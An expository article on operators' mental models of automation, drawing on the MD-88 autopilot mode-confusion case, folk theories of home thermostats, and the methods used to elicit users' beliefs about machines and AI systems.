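# Operators' mental models of automated systems and why they go wrong

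## What a mental model of a machine is

People who operate an automated machine act on beliefs about what it is doing, what it will do next and why. Psychologists call a person's set of such beliefs a mental model. A pilot has a mental model of the autopilot, for example, and a householder has one of the thermostat. These models are rarely accurate in every respect, and their faults can stay hidden for years because a belief that is wrong in one rare situation may work well in all the others.

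A rare situation of this sort came up in a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew realistic two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) retells the case from an account by the NASA researcher Everett Palmer. A crew had levelled off at 2,100 feet and was then cleared to climb to 5,000. The captain entered 5,000 in the altitude window, which armed altitude capture, a function that stops the climb at the selected altitude and holds the aircraft there. Passing 4,000 feet, he pressed a button that made the autopilot climb at a constant airspeed. Three seconds later, the aircraft was close enough to 5,000 feet that the autopilot automatically switched to a mode for levelling off smoothly and disarmed capture. A tenth of a second after that, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to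 about 4,000 feet per minute, which put the autopilot back into a climb, now with no upper limit. As the aircraft went through 5,000 feet he remarked, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." He intervened, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet with the altitude warning sounding.

Nothing had broken, and every change followed from the autopilot's rules. The captain's explanation was mistaken, because capture had armed and then disarmed. Rushby suggests that a pilot in this position might plausibly believe that the pitch mode (the setting for how the aircraft climbs or holds height) controls how the aircraft climbs, that capture controls whether the climb has a limit, and that capture, once armed, stays armed until the aircraft reaches its altitude or the pilot turns it off. This is a reconstruction, since nobody can check what the captain thought, but it fits his remark rather well.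 A pilot who believed that capture never disarms before arrival, and who saw the aircraft fly past its altitude, would conclude that capture had never armed.

Rushby, Crow and Palmer (1999), in *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions*, compare these beliefs with the autopilot's logic by writing each as a state machine, a list of states and the events that lead from one to another. The pilot's version has three states: holding altitude, capture active, and neither. In the real system, "capture active" covers two states, one before levelling off begins and one during it. Selecting a new climb rate is harmless in the first but cancels the altitude limit in the second. A program that tried every sequence of events found the captain's accident in a fraction of a second. It then found a different surprise in a revised design that was supposed to fix the first.

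### Automation, modes and supervisory control

Automation is technology that does all or part of a job that a person used to do or conceivably could do; the textbook chapter *Intro to HCI 20 Automation* defines it similarly. Wickens, Hollands and colleagues (2015), in *Engineering Psychology and Human Performance*, describe a continuum from fully manual work to full automation.

The captain was somewhere in between. He set a target and a rate of climb, and a computer worked the controls. Engineers call this supervisory control, meaning that a person sets goals and watches a machine carry them out. The reference article *Supervisory control* quotes Sheridan's strict definition, in which the operator programs the computer from time to time and continually receives information from it, while the computer itself runs the control loop. A person using manual control feels the valve or lever respond,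 but a supervisor relies mostly on displays and on beliefs about the system behind them.

Modes make those beliefs harder to keep accurate. A mode is a state of the automation that determines what effect an input or event has. The vertical speed wheel, for example, changed the rate of a limited climb in one mode and removed the limit in another. Mode confusion occurs when an operator thinks the system is in a different mode than it is. It is a common source of automation surprises, when working automation does something its operator did not expect.

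### Where the idea came from

The idea goes back at least to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943) that thinking works by modelling. A person translates outside events into symbols, works on the symbols, and translates the result back into a prediction. In this way, an engineer can find out whether a planned bridge will hold a train without building it. Craik compared such a model to Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that looks nothing like the sea but combines oscillations of different frequencies so that its output follows the height of the tide. He also recognised that any working model is an analogy and so must break down somewhere, either because it has properties that the real process lacks or because it is missing some that the process has.

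Anderson, Howe and Tolmie note that two influential but different books titled *Mental Models* appeared in 1983. Philip Johnson-Laird's book gave a general theory of reasoning, while the collection edited by Dedre Gentner and Albert Stevens dealt with what people believe about particular physical domains, such as heat, electricity and falling objects.

Markman and Gentner (2001), in *Thinking*, explain the difference between logical and causal mental models with an example from logic. In Johnson-Laird's theory, a reasoner told that all archers are bakers imagines a few people with both arrows and cakes, and some others with only cakes. The reasoner draws a conclusion by inspecting this imagined group, and problems that require more such groups are harder. The reasoner builds the model in working memory while solving the problem, and needs no knowledge of archery. A causal mental model, the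 kind in the Gentner and Stevens collection, draws on long-term knowledge, and its parts stand for parts of a physical system. Both traditions are associated with Craik, but *Reasoning about possibilities*, an account from the reasoning side, describes Johnson-Laird's later theory as independent of Craik's and says Craik thought people reasoned by verbal rules.

Research on operators uses the causal sense. Gentner (2002), in *Mental Models, Psychology of*, defines a mental model as a "representation of some domain or situation that supports understanding, reasoning, and prediction". People can use one to predict things they have never experienced. For example, most people know at once that they could throw a potato further than a potato chip, even if they have thrown neither. As a system becomes familiar, Gentner reports, people increasingly recall how it behaved before instead of simulating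 it mentally. Recall is quicker, and it works as long as the present case resembles the remembered one.

### Whose model, and of what

The US National Research Council's 1987 report *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction* criticizes writers in the 1980s for often failing to say whose model they meant or what it was a model of. The cognitive scientist Donald Norman had already offered a notation for this in *Some Observations on Mental Models*, a chapter of the Gentner and Stevens collection. In his notation, *t* is the target system. A designer or teacher invents a conceptual model of it, C(*t*), which should be accurate, consistent and complete. The user has a mental model, M(*t*), which need only be workable. A researcher who studies the user can produce only a conceptualization of that mental model, C(M(*t*)).

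Norman (1986), in *Cognitive Engineering*, added the system image, a link between the designer's conceptual model and the user's model that the notation leaves out. The system image consists of the parts the user encounters, such as the knobs, displays, error messages and manual. Users form their model by interpreting this image, without seeing the designer's model directly, so a designer with a perfectly clear model can still leave users with a muddled one.

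In the MD-88 case, the target system is the autopilot, and its designers' conceptual model presumably included the rule that levelling off disarms capture. The system image included a small window, and Rushby identifies its change from "ALT" to blank as the only sign that the autopilot had entered its vulnerable combination of modes. The captain's mental model is what he believed about the autopilot as he reached for the wheel. Rushby's three-state diagram is a researcher's model of that mental model, and it could misrepresent the captain's beliefs even where it describes the autopilot correctly.

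### Function and structure

Norman's refrigerator shows that a person can know a machine in two ways. It had a freezer, a compartment for fresh food, and two controls labeled "freezer" and "fresh food". An instruction plate listed pairs of settings for results such as colder fresh food, with directions to set both controls and wait 24 hours.

An owner who learns the plate has a functional model, a set of beliefs about what the system does in response to actions and events, such as that the fresh food will be colder after a day with these settings. A structural model consists of beliefs about the parts inside and how they produce the behaviour. The labels suggest a wrong structural model, in which each compartment has its own cooling unit and control. Norman suspected that the refrigerator had a single cooling unit and a single thermostat, and that a workable description would have one control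 set the thermostat while the other divided the cold air between the compartments. In that description, the controls interact because sending more cold air to the freezer leaves a smaller share for the fresh food.

A functional model is enough for everyday use. Structural models help with breakdowns but are hard to acquire from use alone, according to UC Irvine's *Mental models*, a short teaching page. Suppose the fresh food in a refrigerator turns warm while the freezer stays cold. Someone who knows that one cooling unit serves both compartments can infer that the unit is running and that the trouble is in how the air divides between them, which they could not work out from the instruction plate.

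Some users have neither kind of model. The National Research Council report describes people on the Michigan Terminal System, a mainframe operating system, who printed files by typing two nearly meaningless command strings from memory. They knew how to change only the file name. Rote sequences like these work until something goes wrong, and then the user has no model to help work out the problem.

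Norman used the refrigerator to introduce two gaps between people and machines. The gulf of execution is the gap between what a person wants and the actions the system accepts. The gulf of evaluation is the gap between what the system shows and what the person needs to know about its state.

### What people's models are like

Norman's 1983 chapter draws on his observations of people using calculators, text editors, cameras and other devices. In the calculator work, he asked people to think aloud while solving arithmetic problems and questioned them afterwards. These were close observations, not a controlled experiment, so they show what kinds of belief occur but provide little evidence of how common they are.

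He found that people's models were incomplete, with "huge areas of uncertainties", and that people were poor at running them in their heads. The models were unstable, since people forgot details of machines they had not used for a while. They also lacked firm boundaries. Most of the calculator users had used several machines and were often unsure which feature belonged to which.

People were also superstitious about clearing the calculators. Only one of the three types, the simple four-function one, needed clearing before a new problem, but everyone cleared every type and pressed the button several times. "You never know", one of them said, because sometimes a press doesn't register. The habit had some basis, since the four-function machine needed two presses to clear all its registers. The same uncertainty made people reluctant to press CLEAR in the middle of a problem, for fear of wiping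 too much. One woman wrote her partial results on paper because she did not trust herself to use the calculator's memory.

Norman treats this as reasonable, because an extra press takes almost no effort and a rule that works on every calculator saves users from remembering which machine needs what. People will accept extra physical work to save mental work, and he lists this parsimony as a general property of mental models. An observer can't infer false beliefs from odd behaviour alone, since some of these users knew that the extra presses were unnecessary.

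Experience does not reliably correct a mental model. The National Research Council report describes a 1981 study by Richard Mayer and Piraye Bayman in which students who were all used to calculators predicted the results of key sequences. Some expected the machine to calculate as soon as they pressed a number key, some when they pressed an operation key such as plus, and some only when they pressed the equals key. People can use a device for years without encountering the cases that would distinguish these theories.

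### Ways a model can be wrong

Craik's remark about how analogies fail helps to start classifying the errors. A model can lack a rule that the machine has. The captain's apparent model lacked the rule that levelling off disarms capture, though the rest of it could have been correct.

A mental model can also contain a rule that the machine lacks. The National Research Council report mentions a student who concluded that the plus and equals keys on a calculator did nothing, because pressing them did not change the display. The student had reasoned from the evidence, but it was poor evidence because the display did not show what the keys had done.

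Many false rules are carried over from another machine, where they were true. People who moved from typewriters to word processors learned quickly where the two machines worked alike but kept making errors where they differed. The return key is a standard example, because a typist returns the carriage at the end of every line, while a word processor starts most new lines by itself. A carried-over rule is hard to spot because the operator has years of good evidence for it from the earlier machine.

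A belief about a machine can be wrong because it is out of date. If the captain thought that capture was still on, he had been right until a tenth of a second before he touched the wheel, which is too little time for anyone to notice a small window going blank and stop a moving hand. Knowing the missing rule might still have saved him by making him wary of the wheel near 5,000 feet. Software updates can also make a belief wrong after it has been right for years.

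Finally, a person may know the right rule and not use it. Asked what path a ball takes when someone whirls it on a string and lets go, a fair proportion of college students answer that it keeps curving, when in fact it leaves in a straight line. Gentner reports that students often keep this belief even after learning Newton's laws in class. Psychologists call knowledge inert when a person can recite it but does not apply it when the situation calls for it. Knowledge may be inert partly because novices store what they know in pieces, each tied to its own context. Gentner describes people who explain a towel drying in the sun and a puddle evaporating quite differently, and see no connection. A pilot with inert knowledge of the autopilot's modes could pass a written test on them and still turn the wheel at 4,000 feet.

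## The home thermostat: wrong theories that partly work

A simple home thermostat is a temperature-controlled switch with a dial that sets the target. The switch turns the furnace on when the room cools slightly below the target and off when it warms slightly above. The furnace burns at only one rate, so the thermostat can change only how long it runs.

Many people misunderstand how a home thermostat works. *Two Theories of Home Heat Control* (Kempton, 1986) describes two folk theories, informal explanations that people pick up from experience and each other. In the feedback theory, the dial sets the temperature at which the furnace switches on and off, which is roughly correct. In the valve theory, the dial sets how hard the furnace runs, as a tap sets the flow of water. The valve theory is a sensible guess, because homes contain many taps and burners but few visible devices that regulate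 themselves. It also used to be true of some heating. *Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics* (Kane and Sharma, 2019) traces it to radiators that warmed a room faster when someone opened the steam valve.

### Kempton's evidence

Kempton used two sets of interviews from Michigan. The first covered energy use in 30 households and often included little about thermostats. The second, eight interviews with 12 people, focused on comfort and thermostats.

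A well-educated man in his thirties, whom Kempton calls Bill, gave the clearest version of the valve theory. He compared the dial to a car's gas pedal. If he was cold, he might turn it up high to get a lot of warm air out fast, then turn it down. But sometimes a "Calvinist or Puritan feeling" that this was sinful made him set the dial to the final temperature and wait, as a believer in the feedback theory would. Someone who saw only how he used the thermostat could have mistaken which theory he held.

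Bill called himself ignorant about thermostats, although he had a fairly complete theory of them. He remembered hearing his parents' furnace go on and off by itself at night, which a valve would not explain. When questioned, he suggested that some thermostats were more sophisticated and could measure the room's temperature. Seven months later he told Kempton that he had forgotten this idea and had probably gone back to using the dial as before.

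To study behaviour, Kempton used hourly thermostat settings that Princeton University had recorded over two years in 26 identical New Jersey townhouses. He compared two of the houses. In one, the setting usually changed when the household's activities did, such as in the morning or around mealtimes. In the other, somebody changed it at least hourly whenever anyone seemed to be awake, and the settings ranged from 61 to 85°F (16 to 29°C). Kempton attributed the second pattern to the valve theory, but he had no interviews with any of the families, and he acknowledged that a disagreement over the right temperature could produce the same pattern.

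Kempton's estimate of how common the theories are is also rough. Two of the 12 people in the thermostat interviews gave the valve theory in full, and at least three more gave part of it. In a Welsh study of 38 houses, 62% of residents said that turning the thermostat up full would warm a cold house to the desired temperature faster. Dedre Gentner and Yvette Tenney put a similar question to 43 college students in Massachusetts, and between 24% and 46% said they would turn the dial past the temperature they wanted, depending on which comparable situations they had just considered. Some of the students may therefore have settled on a theory only when asked. From these small samples, Kempton estimated that 25% to 50% of Americans used at least part of the valve theory. He gave no separate figure for the feedback theory and suspected that most people combined the two.

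### A cold house, set to 20 or to 28

Suppose a house has cooled to 14°C on a freezing day, and its owner comes home and wants it at 20°C. According to the valve theory, setting the dial to 28°C makes the furnace burn harder, so the house reaches 20°C sooner. According to the feedback theory, the furnace burns at the same rate whether the dial is set to 20°C or 28°C, and the setting only determines when it stops.

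The feedback theory is right for a simple furnace. If the house takes an hour to reach 20 degrees with the dial at 20, it also takes an hour to reach 20 with the dial at 28. An owner who sets the dial to 28 and turns it back when the house reaches 20 wastes a little attention but no fuel. If the owner forgets to turn it back, the furnace wastes fuel by continuing to heat the house towards 28.

The cost depends on how fast the house loses heat, which is roughly proportional to the difference between the temperatures inside and outside:

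heat loss per hour = *k* × (inside temperature − outside temperature)

Here *k* is a constant for the house that depends on its size, insulation and draughts. With 0°C outside, the hourly loss is 20*k* at the lower setting and 28*k* at the higher one, so the furnace must supply 40% more heat each hour to hold the house at 28°C. It must also supply the heat to warm the house by the extra eight degrees. On a milder day, with 10°C outside, the hourly losses are 10*k* and 18*k*, so the house loses 80% more heat at the higher setting.

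### Accurate and adequate models

A mental model is accurate if it matches how the machine works, and adequate if it leads a person to actions that meet their goals without unacceptable drawbacks. Norman's calculator users, who pressed CLEAR several times on every machine, had an adequate rule. Kempton argues that the valve theory is adequate in a stronger sense, since it sometimes leads people to better choices than the simple feedback theory does.

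One piece of advice, to turn the heat up in cold weather, helps in many houses, although believers in the feedback theory see no need for it because the thermostat will compensate. The thermostat measures the temperature in only one place, and in these houses draughts and uneven heating leave other rooms colder on cold days. A higher setting makes those rooms comfortable.

Turning the dial well up on entering a cold house does not bring the air to 20°C any sooner. But a person may still feel cold when the air reaches 20°C, because their clothes and the walls warm more slowly, and letting the air go above 20°C for a while helps. Kempton did not measure the size of this effect, and someone who understood it could get the same benefit by deliberately choosing a slightly higher setting.

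The strongest case is night setback, turning the thermostat down at bedtime to save fuel. In the valve theory, a lower setting means a smaller flame, so night setback obviously saves fuel. One woman told Kempton that her husband, who believed the feedback theory, was sure it didn't, because he thought reheating the house and everything in it would use more fuel than keeping it warm all night.

The husband left out heat loss. As the house cools, it gives up stored heat that the furnace would otherwise have had to supply, and in the morning the furnace must replace that heat, so the two amounts cancel. Turning the thermostat down still saves heat, because a cooler house loses less every hour. When it is 0°C outside, for example, a house at 15°C loses a quarter less heat than one at 20°C. The husband reached the wrong conclusion even though he had a better account of the thermostat than the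 valve theory, which gives the right advice for the wrong reason.

Kempton feared that converting people to the feedback theory might therefore do harm, by removing their reason to turn the heat down at night. He had estimated that changes in thermostat use since the 1973 oil embargo saved American households about $5 billion a year. But he had little evidence that people who held the valve theory turned their heat down more at night. He wrote only that some interviews suggested they were more likely to believe that doing so saved energy.

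Kempton's own companion study, *Homeowner's Models of the Heating System and Heat Loss*, points, if anything, the other way. It matched interviews to recorded thermostat settings in seven Michigan houses. One couple kept a regular schedule, setting the thermostat to about 62°F at night and 70 or 72°F when they were home. The husband held the feedback theory and also knew that heat loss depends on the difference between indoor and outdoor temperatures. The household that used its thermostat most like a valve had no clear daily pattern, and its settings ranged from 50 to 86°F (10 to 30°C).

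This second household still managed well enough. Jonelle, who headed it, lived with her mother, three grandchildren and occasional visitors, and somebody was usually there to turn the dial when the house felt too hot or too cold. She knew that the furnace came on when the house cooled, but she also spoke of a "high heat" that came out at higher settings. A year later, a new head of household left the thermostat at one setting all day. After a rough correction for the weather, the house used more energy than before. That setting was slightly higher, so this was not a clean comparison of the two methods, but it does show that constantly adjusting the thermostat need not waste energy if someone is there to do it.

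Another false belief among the Michigan residents had no measurable effect. Everyone who gave a clear answer thought that a house loses heat in proportion to the volume of the heated space, when it actually loses heat through its outer surfaces. They therefore expected that shutting off a room with no outside walls would reduce heat loss. But the rooms they shut off all had outside walls, so the belief never caused a bad choice. It could have caused one if they had been deciding whether to shut off a large room with one outside wall or a slightly smaller addition with three.

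Kempton did not conclude that people should keep the valve theory. People who hold the feedback theory can correct their mistake about night setback by learning about heat loss, but people who hold the valve theory have to replace the whole theory to understand why the furnace turns itself off. Three people told him they had repeatedly failed to persuade a spouse that turning the dial up did not heat the house faster. He thought they needed to teach an entire theory instead of arguing against one belief.

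### When the heater is different

The valve theory is more accurate if the heater can vary its output. Few home furnaces could do this in 1986, but some now can. The blog post *thermostats mental models and physics* (2013) describes its writer's furnace, which has a modulating gas valve that can adjust the flame. If the controls respond to the gap between the room temperature and the setting, turning the dial from 20 to 28 may make such a furnace burn harder and warm the house faster, as the valve theory predicts.

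Heat pumps complicate the advice further. A heat pump moves heat in from outdoors and can deliver around three units of heat for each unit of electricity. Many also have a backup electric heater, which delivers only one. In some systems the backup comes on when the room is far below the setting. Someone who turns the dial from 20 to 28 in a cold house may then get heat faster but pay about three times as much for the backup's heat.

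Night setback with a heat pump can also save nothing, or even waste energy, if the backup heater does much of the reheating in the morning. The husband who thought that setback wasted fuel was wrong about his furnace, but he could be right about a heat pump, though not for the reason he gave. The valve believer's rule that a lower setting always saves money worked for years with the furnace, but it can fail with a heat pump even though the dial is the same.

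### Later homes and later thermostats

Modern heating systems often have several controls, and a person may misunderstand how they work together. In Revell's doctoral thesis, *Mental Models* (2015), six households in matched university housing in Southampton described their heating. Most of the participants were overseas postgraduates with families, and all came from warm countries where central heating is uncommon, so they do not represent British households in general. Four held a feedback theory of the thermostat. A fifth wrongly thought that each setting made the boiler heat a particular volume of water, but the belief did little harm because she left the thermostat at one setting and controlled the boiler with a timer.

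The sixth left the thermostat out of her account. When she pressed a button to turn on the heating outside its scheduled hours, the boiler stopped after about 15 minutes. "It doesn't obey me", she said. Revell thinks the air around the thermostat had probably reached its setting, but the user could not have worked this out because she did not know the thermostat was involved. She sometimes used a portable electric heater instead. Official advice to turn the thermostat down by one degree would have been of little use to her.

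Even people with the same theory of the thermostat can heat their homes very differently. *When energy saving advice leads to more, rather than less, consumption* (Revell and Stanton, 2015) compares three households that all held the feedback theory. According to the thesis, two of them had an average setting of 20°C during one week in November 2011, but the boiler in one ran for more than twice as long as in the other. The heavier user heated mainly between 9 pm and 1 am, yet the recorded temperature never reached 20°C. Revell and Stanton connect the differences to heat loss and the movement of warm air through the house, which the feedback theory omits. Heating at night cannot fully explain the longer boiler time, since a cooler house should lose less heat overall. The cause remains uncertain because the data cover only three households and one week.

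Revell also tested a redesigned control panel in a simulated home. People who used it understood the system better and kept the house at its target temperature for longer. That is a gain in comfort and control, but not evidence that they would use less fuel.

Researchers can now use internet-connected thermostats to study far more homes, though without asking anyone what they believe. Kane and Sharma used data from about 27,000 thermostats and focused on roughly 1,400 homes whose owners reported living alone. In the hour after changing the temperature by hand, about 28% of people made no further change, 52% made one, and 20% made more than one. The researchers took making more than one further change as a sign of the valve theory. They say their results agree with Kempton's finding that about 30% of people hold the valve theory and 70% the feedback theory, but Kempton reported no such split.

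Studying people who live alone avoids one problem with his townhouse recordings, which is that several people may change the same thermostat. In Southampton, a woman with a clear feedback theory kept turning the thermostat down to 20 after her husband had turned it up to 22, and from the settings alone she would have seemed to hold a valve theory. But people who live alone can still misjudge what temperature will feel comfortable, as Kane and Sharma recognise, so repeated changes are weak evidence of what anyone thinks the dial does.

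A programmable thermostat can turn the heat down every night even if its owner thinks it works like a valve. But the owner has to set the schedule first, and Revell cites a review in which almost half of homeowners with these devices programmed them only sometimes, rarely or never. *Making Energy Savings Easier*, which proposes ways to measure thermostat usability, links poor interfaces to mistakes and wasted energy. In *Heating in human-HVAC interaction for smart homes*, Korus-Du, Stevens and colleagues (2026) review 541 studies and argue that residents need to be able to see what automated heating is doing and correct it.

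When a thermostat learns from its users, they can also be wrong about what it learns. *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* (2024) discusses an earlier trial of a thermostat called SmartThermo, which took energy prices into account when learning what temperatures people preferred. In interviews at the end of the trial, three of the 20 users said they had never thought about what it was learning. Most of the others understood it fairly well, but several believed that it learned their preferred temperature for each time of day and did not realise that price mattered. Such a user might turn the heat up at seven one evening and expect the house to be just as warm at seven the next. If the price had risen by then, the thermostat could set a lower temperature, and the user would not know why.

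## How researchers find out what people believe about a machine

Kempton learned what Bill believed about his thermostat by asking him, while Kane and Sharma inferred people's beliefs only from how often they changed the setting. Researchers call both approaches elicitation, which means putting a person's mental model into a form that others can examine. In a proposal for a workshop called *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027) sort the common methods into four groups: talk that the researcher leads, talk that the participant leads, structured judgements such as tests, and things that participants make, such as drawings. They warn that results are hard to compare because each method makes its own assumptions about what a mental model is.

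### Asking and listening

In an interview, the researcher asks how the machine works and what it would do in various situations, then follows up on the answers. Some researchers instead ask people short questions while they work. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, describes these as the typical ways of studying what users believe about computer systems. Interviews bring out reasons and comparisons, such as Bill's gas pedal, that a record of behaviour would not show. They miss whatever the interviewer doesn't think to ask and whatever the person can't put into words.

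In a think-aloud study, people say what they are thinking as they carry out a task, so they don't have to rely on memory. The researcher then searches the transcript for statements about the machine. In *On Looking into the Black Box*, a critical review of research on mental models, Rouse and Morris (1985) consider such transcripts useful but far from conclusive. The transcripts show what a person is thinking about, but not much about how the person is thinking. Someone who pictures a machine has to translate the picture into words, which may distort it. Rouse and Morris would mostly use transcripts to suggest hypotheses and then test those by experiment.

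In teach-back, the participant explains the machine to the researcher, who plays a beginner and marks the explanation against a list of facts about the machine. Teaching makes people give a connected account, which exposes gaps that short answers would hide. However, the score also depends on how well people explain things, and they lose marks for leaving out what seems too obvious to mention. Rouse and Morris point out that engineers may assume operators see a system the way engineers do. A marking list written by engineers would build that assumption into the score.

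### Drawings, cards and ratings

Researchers can also ask people to draw the machine, usually as parts connected by arrows. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues cite a study in which users of voice assistants drew the surroundings they imagined for the assistant. Drawing suits structural models because it shows which parts a person thinks exist and where. It is much worse at showing rules about time and conditions. A pilot could easily draw an autopilot connected to an altitude window, but would struggle to draw the rule that levelling off disarms capture.

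Card sorting shows how people group things. Participants sort cards, each with a term on it, into piles and often name the piles, according to *Mental modeling*, a page in the handbook of the software company GitLab. The researcher may add blank cards so that participants can write their own terms. A driver might put automatic braking and lane keeping in one pile called "drives for me", a grouping that a question about either feature alone might have missed. But two drivers can make identical piles for different reasons.

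With relatedness ratings, participants score how closely each pair of terms is related. A list of *n* terms has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 terms need 45 ratings and 30 terms need 435, which is a lot to ask of a participant. Software can then turn the ratings into a network that links the most closely related terms, and compare one person's network with another's. Roger Schvaneveldt led an influential study of fighter pilots using this method. The experts' models resembled each other more than the novices' did, UX Magazine reports. But people can share a model that is wrong, and a link between "throttle" and "speed" does not show how a pilot thinks the throttle affects speed.

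### Scales and tests

The cheapest method is a comprehension scale, on which people rate their own understanding, say from 1 to 7. Thousands of people can fill one in, but it measures how well they think they understand. They may also differ over what "understand" means. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone trying to pair a phone with a Bluetooth speaker who asks "How does this work?" This person wants instructions, not an explanation of short-range radio waves. Someone who can pair the two might honestly choose 7 even if the researcher meant to ask about the radio.

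In a prediction test, the researcher describes some situations and the participant says what the machine will do in each. The researcher can check the answers against what the machine does, and the participant does not have to explain anything. But a correct prediction may come from remembering the same situation, from a good theory, or from a bad theory that happens to give the right answer.

Another approach is to describe something puzzling that the machine did and ask people why it happened. To answer, they have to work out which piece of their knowledge applies, so the method is good at detecting inert knowledge, which people can recite but fail to use. Researchers have used it with airline pilots. But the question tells pilots that something odd has happened, which they might not have noticed in the cockpit.

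Real surprises can also be informative. *Understanding Mental Models of AI through Player-AI Interaction* (2021) describes a study by Gero and colleagues in which people played a cooperative word-guessing game with an AI. The players tended to revise their mental models when they encountered anomalies. Gero and colleagues relied on surveys and thinking aloud, and the 2021 paper proposes using people's moves in a game as further evidence. With this method, players don't have to describe their beliefs, but their moves can be as ambiguous as Kane and Sharma's thermostat settings.

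### One user, two scores

An invented example shows how two of these methods can disagree about the same person. Suppose an automatic door follows four rules:

1. A sensor above the door opens it when something moves nearby.
2. The door closes after five seconds without movement.
3. A light beam across the doorway holds the door open while anything blocks it.
4. After 10 pm the door ignores movement outside, but still opens for people leaving.

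In a teach-back, a woman who has used an automatic door for years explains how it works. She says a plate under the floor detects a person's weight. According to her, the door opens when someone steps on the plate and closes when they step off, and late at night it works only from the inside. With one point for each rule she gets right, she scores one out of four, for the rule about late-night use.

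She then takes a prediction test with six questions.

| Situation | What the door does | What she predicts |
|---|---|---|
| She walks up at noon | Opens | Opens |
| She walks through and away | Closes | Closes |
| She stops in the doorway | Stays open | Stays open |
| She arrives from outside at 11 pm | Stays shut | Stays shut |
| She leaves from inside at 11 pm | Opens | Opens |
| She stands still just outside at noon | Opens, then closes | Opens and stays open |

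She gets five of the six predictions right. She looks nearly expert on the prediction test but ignorant in teach-back, because the test measured her functional model and teach-back mostly measured her structural model. Her theory about the plate is wrong, but she rarely finds out because people who walk through a door are both heavy and moving.

The prediction score also depends heavily on the questions. If the researcher replaces the second and third with a balloon drifting towards the door and an umbrella waved from just beyond the imagined plate, she predicts that the door will stay shut both times. It opens, and her score drops to three out of six even though her beliefs haven't changed. A useful prediction test therefore needs situations in which the likely theories lead to different predictions. The researcher has to know or guess those theories beforehand, and an interview is a good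 way to find them.

The scores can also differ in the other direction. If she reads a notice about the sensor and memorises all four rules, she'll get full marks on the teach-back but may still imagine the plate when someone asks her about the balloon.

### Knowledge that people cannot put into words

Skilled operators often know more than they can put into words. Rouse and Morris mention air traffic controllers who struggled to describe their "picture" of the traffic, and people who could predict the next values in a series but had trouble saying how. Psychologists call this tacit knowledge, and a researcher who relies on interviews may mistake it for ignorance.

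Experiments can sometimes provide indirect evidence about people's mental models. Rouse and Morris describe one by Kessel and Wickens, who trained some people to control a system by hand and others to monitor it under automatic control. Everyone then monitored the automatic system. Those who had trained by hand did better, although they could no longer feel the control stick move. Kessel and Wickens inferred that the two groups had learned to use different information, and so had different mental models. The experiment is decent evidence that the models differed, but it shows little about what they contained.

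Rouse and Morris offer a rule of thumb for choosing a method. Having people talk about the system works best when the task already requires deliberate reasoning, as in solving a physics problem. Inferring beliefs from behaviour works best when the task leaves little choice, as in steering to keep a pointer on a target, because anyone who performs well must have adapted to the system. Beliefs are hardest to study when people have plenty of choice and little awareness of how they decide. Supervisory control is around the middle of their chart, which may be why its researchers use so many methods.

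### Answers that the question creates

People will usually answer a question about a machine even if they have never thought about it. Bill may have improvised his idea about more sophisticated thermostats, which he had forgotten seven months later. Asking again after a delay can help separate settled beliefs from improvised ones.

A researcher's questions can also teach people about the machine. Someone who is asked "Does the door notice whether you are moving?" learns that it might. Rouse and Morris compare this to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, suggesting that the more thoroughly a researcher measures a person's current mental model, the more the measurement interferes with how that model develops. They admit that the comparison is pure conjecture. In practice, though, if people take the same test before and after training, some of their improvement may come from having taken it before.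 Researchers can measure this effect by giving the test twice to a second group that gets no training.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil demonstrated a further problem with self-ratings in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener, then wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of them. After that, they tried to answer a question that required understanding the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again on the same scale.

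People rated their understanding lower after they had tried to explain how something worked. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for facts such as capital cities, stories such as film plots, or procedures such as cooking pasta. This suggests that people judge their knowledge of how to operate a machine more accurately than their knowledge of how it works. Part of the illusion may come from people treating information they can easily look up as if they already knew it. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that the problem will grow as search engines and AI make information easier to look up.

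In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers et al. (2023) report three preregistered studies in which trying to explain one thing lowered people's ratings of their understanding of quite different things. After trying to explain a zipper, for example, people reported knowing less about how snow forms. The usual explanation for the fall in ratings, that people discover gaps in their knowledge of the thing they are explaining, therefore can't be complete. The attempt seems to make people more modest in general. So a researcher who uses both a teach-back and a comprehension scale will probably get lower ratings if the teach-back comes first, even if nobody's understanding of the machine has changed.

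### How researchers have studied beliefs about AI

The choice of method matters a great deal for AI systems, whose workings users can rarely see. In *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy (2026) systematically reviewed 88 empirical studies that elicited people's mental models of such systems. They recorded how each study defined and elicited mental models and what type of model its method assumed, then examined whether these choices were related to the type of AI system.

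Some of the studies evaluated what people understood about a particular system, while others explored what lay people believe about a whole class of systems, such as chatbots. The studies also went beyond the usual division into functional and structural models. Some looked for analogies, like Bill's gas pedal, and others looked for beliefs that treat the machine as a person, like the Southampton resident's complaint that her boiler didn't obey her.

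The third and most troubling finding is that the type of system and the habits of each research community shaped the choice of method more than any theory of mental models did, especially in research on predictive and explainable AI and on automated or driver-assistance vehicles. So if drivers appear to have different sorts of beliefs from people who use a medical classifier, some of the difference may come from how researchers asked. Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy propose nine practical guidelines to make the choice of method more deliberate and the results easier to compare.

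### Whether the concept explains anything

Some criticism concerns the concept of a mental model itself. Rouse and Morris found surprisingly few explicit definitions of the term, and thought that many writers used it to mean knowledge. Research on that basis risked concluding only that "humans have to know something in order to perform their tasks". They proposed that mental models are the mechanisms people use to describe a system's purpose and form, explain its workings and present state, and predict its future states. They conceded that even this definition did not fully separate models from knowledge. The National Research Council report preferred a narrower definition that left out purpose and form, on the grounds that they are of little help to someone trying to use the system.

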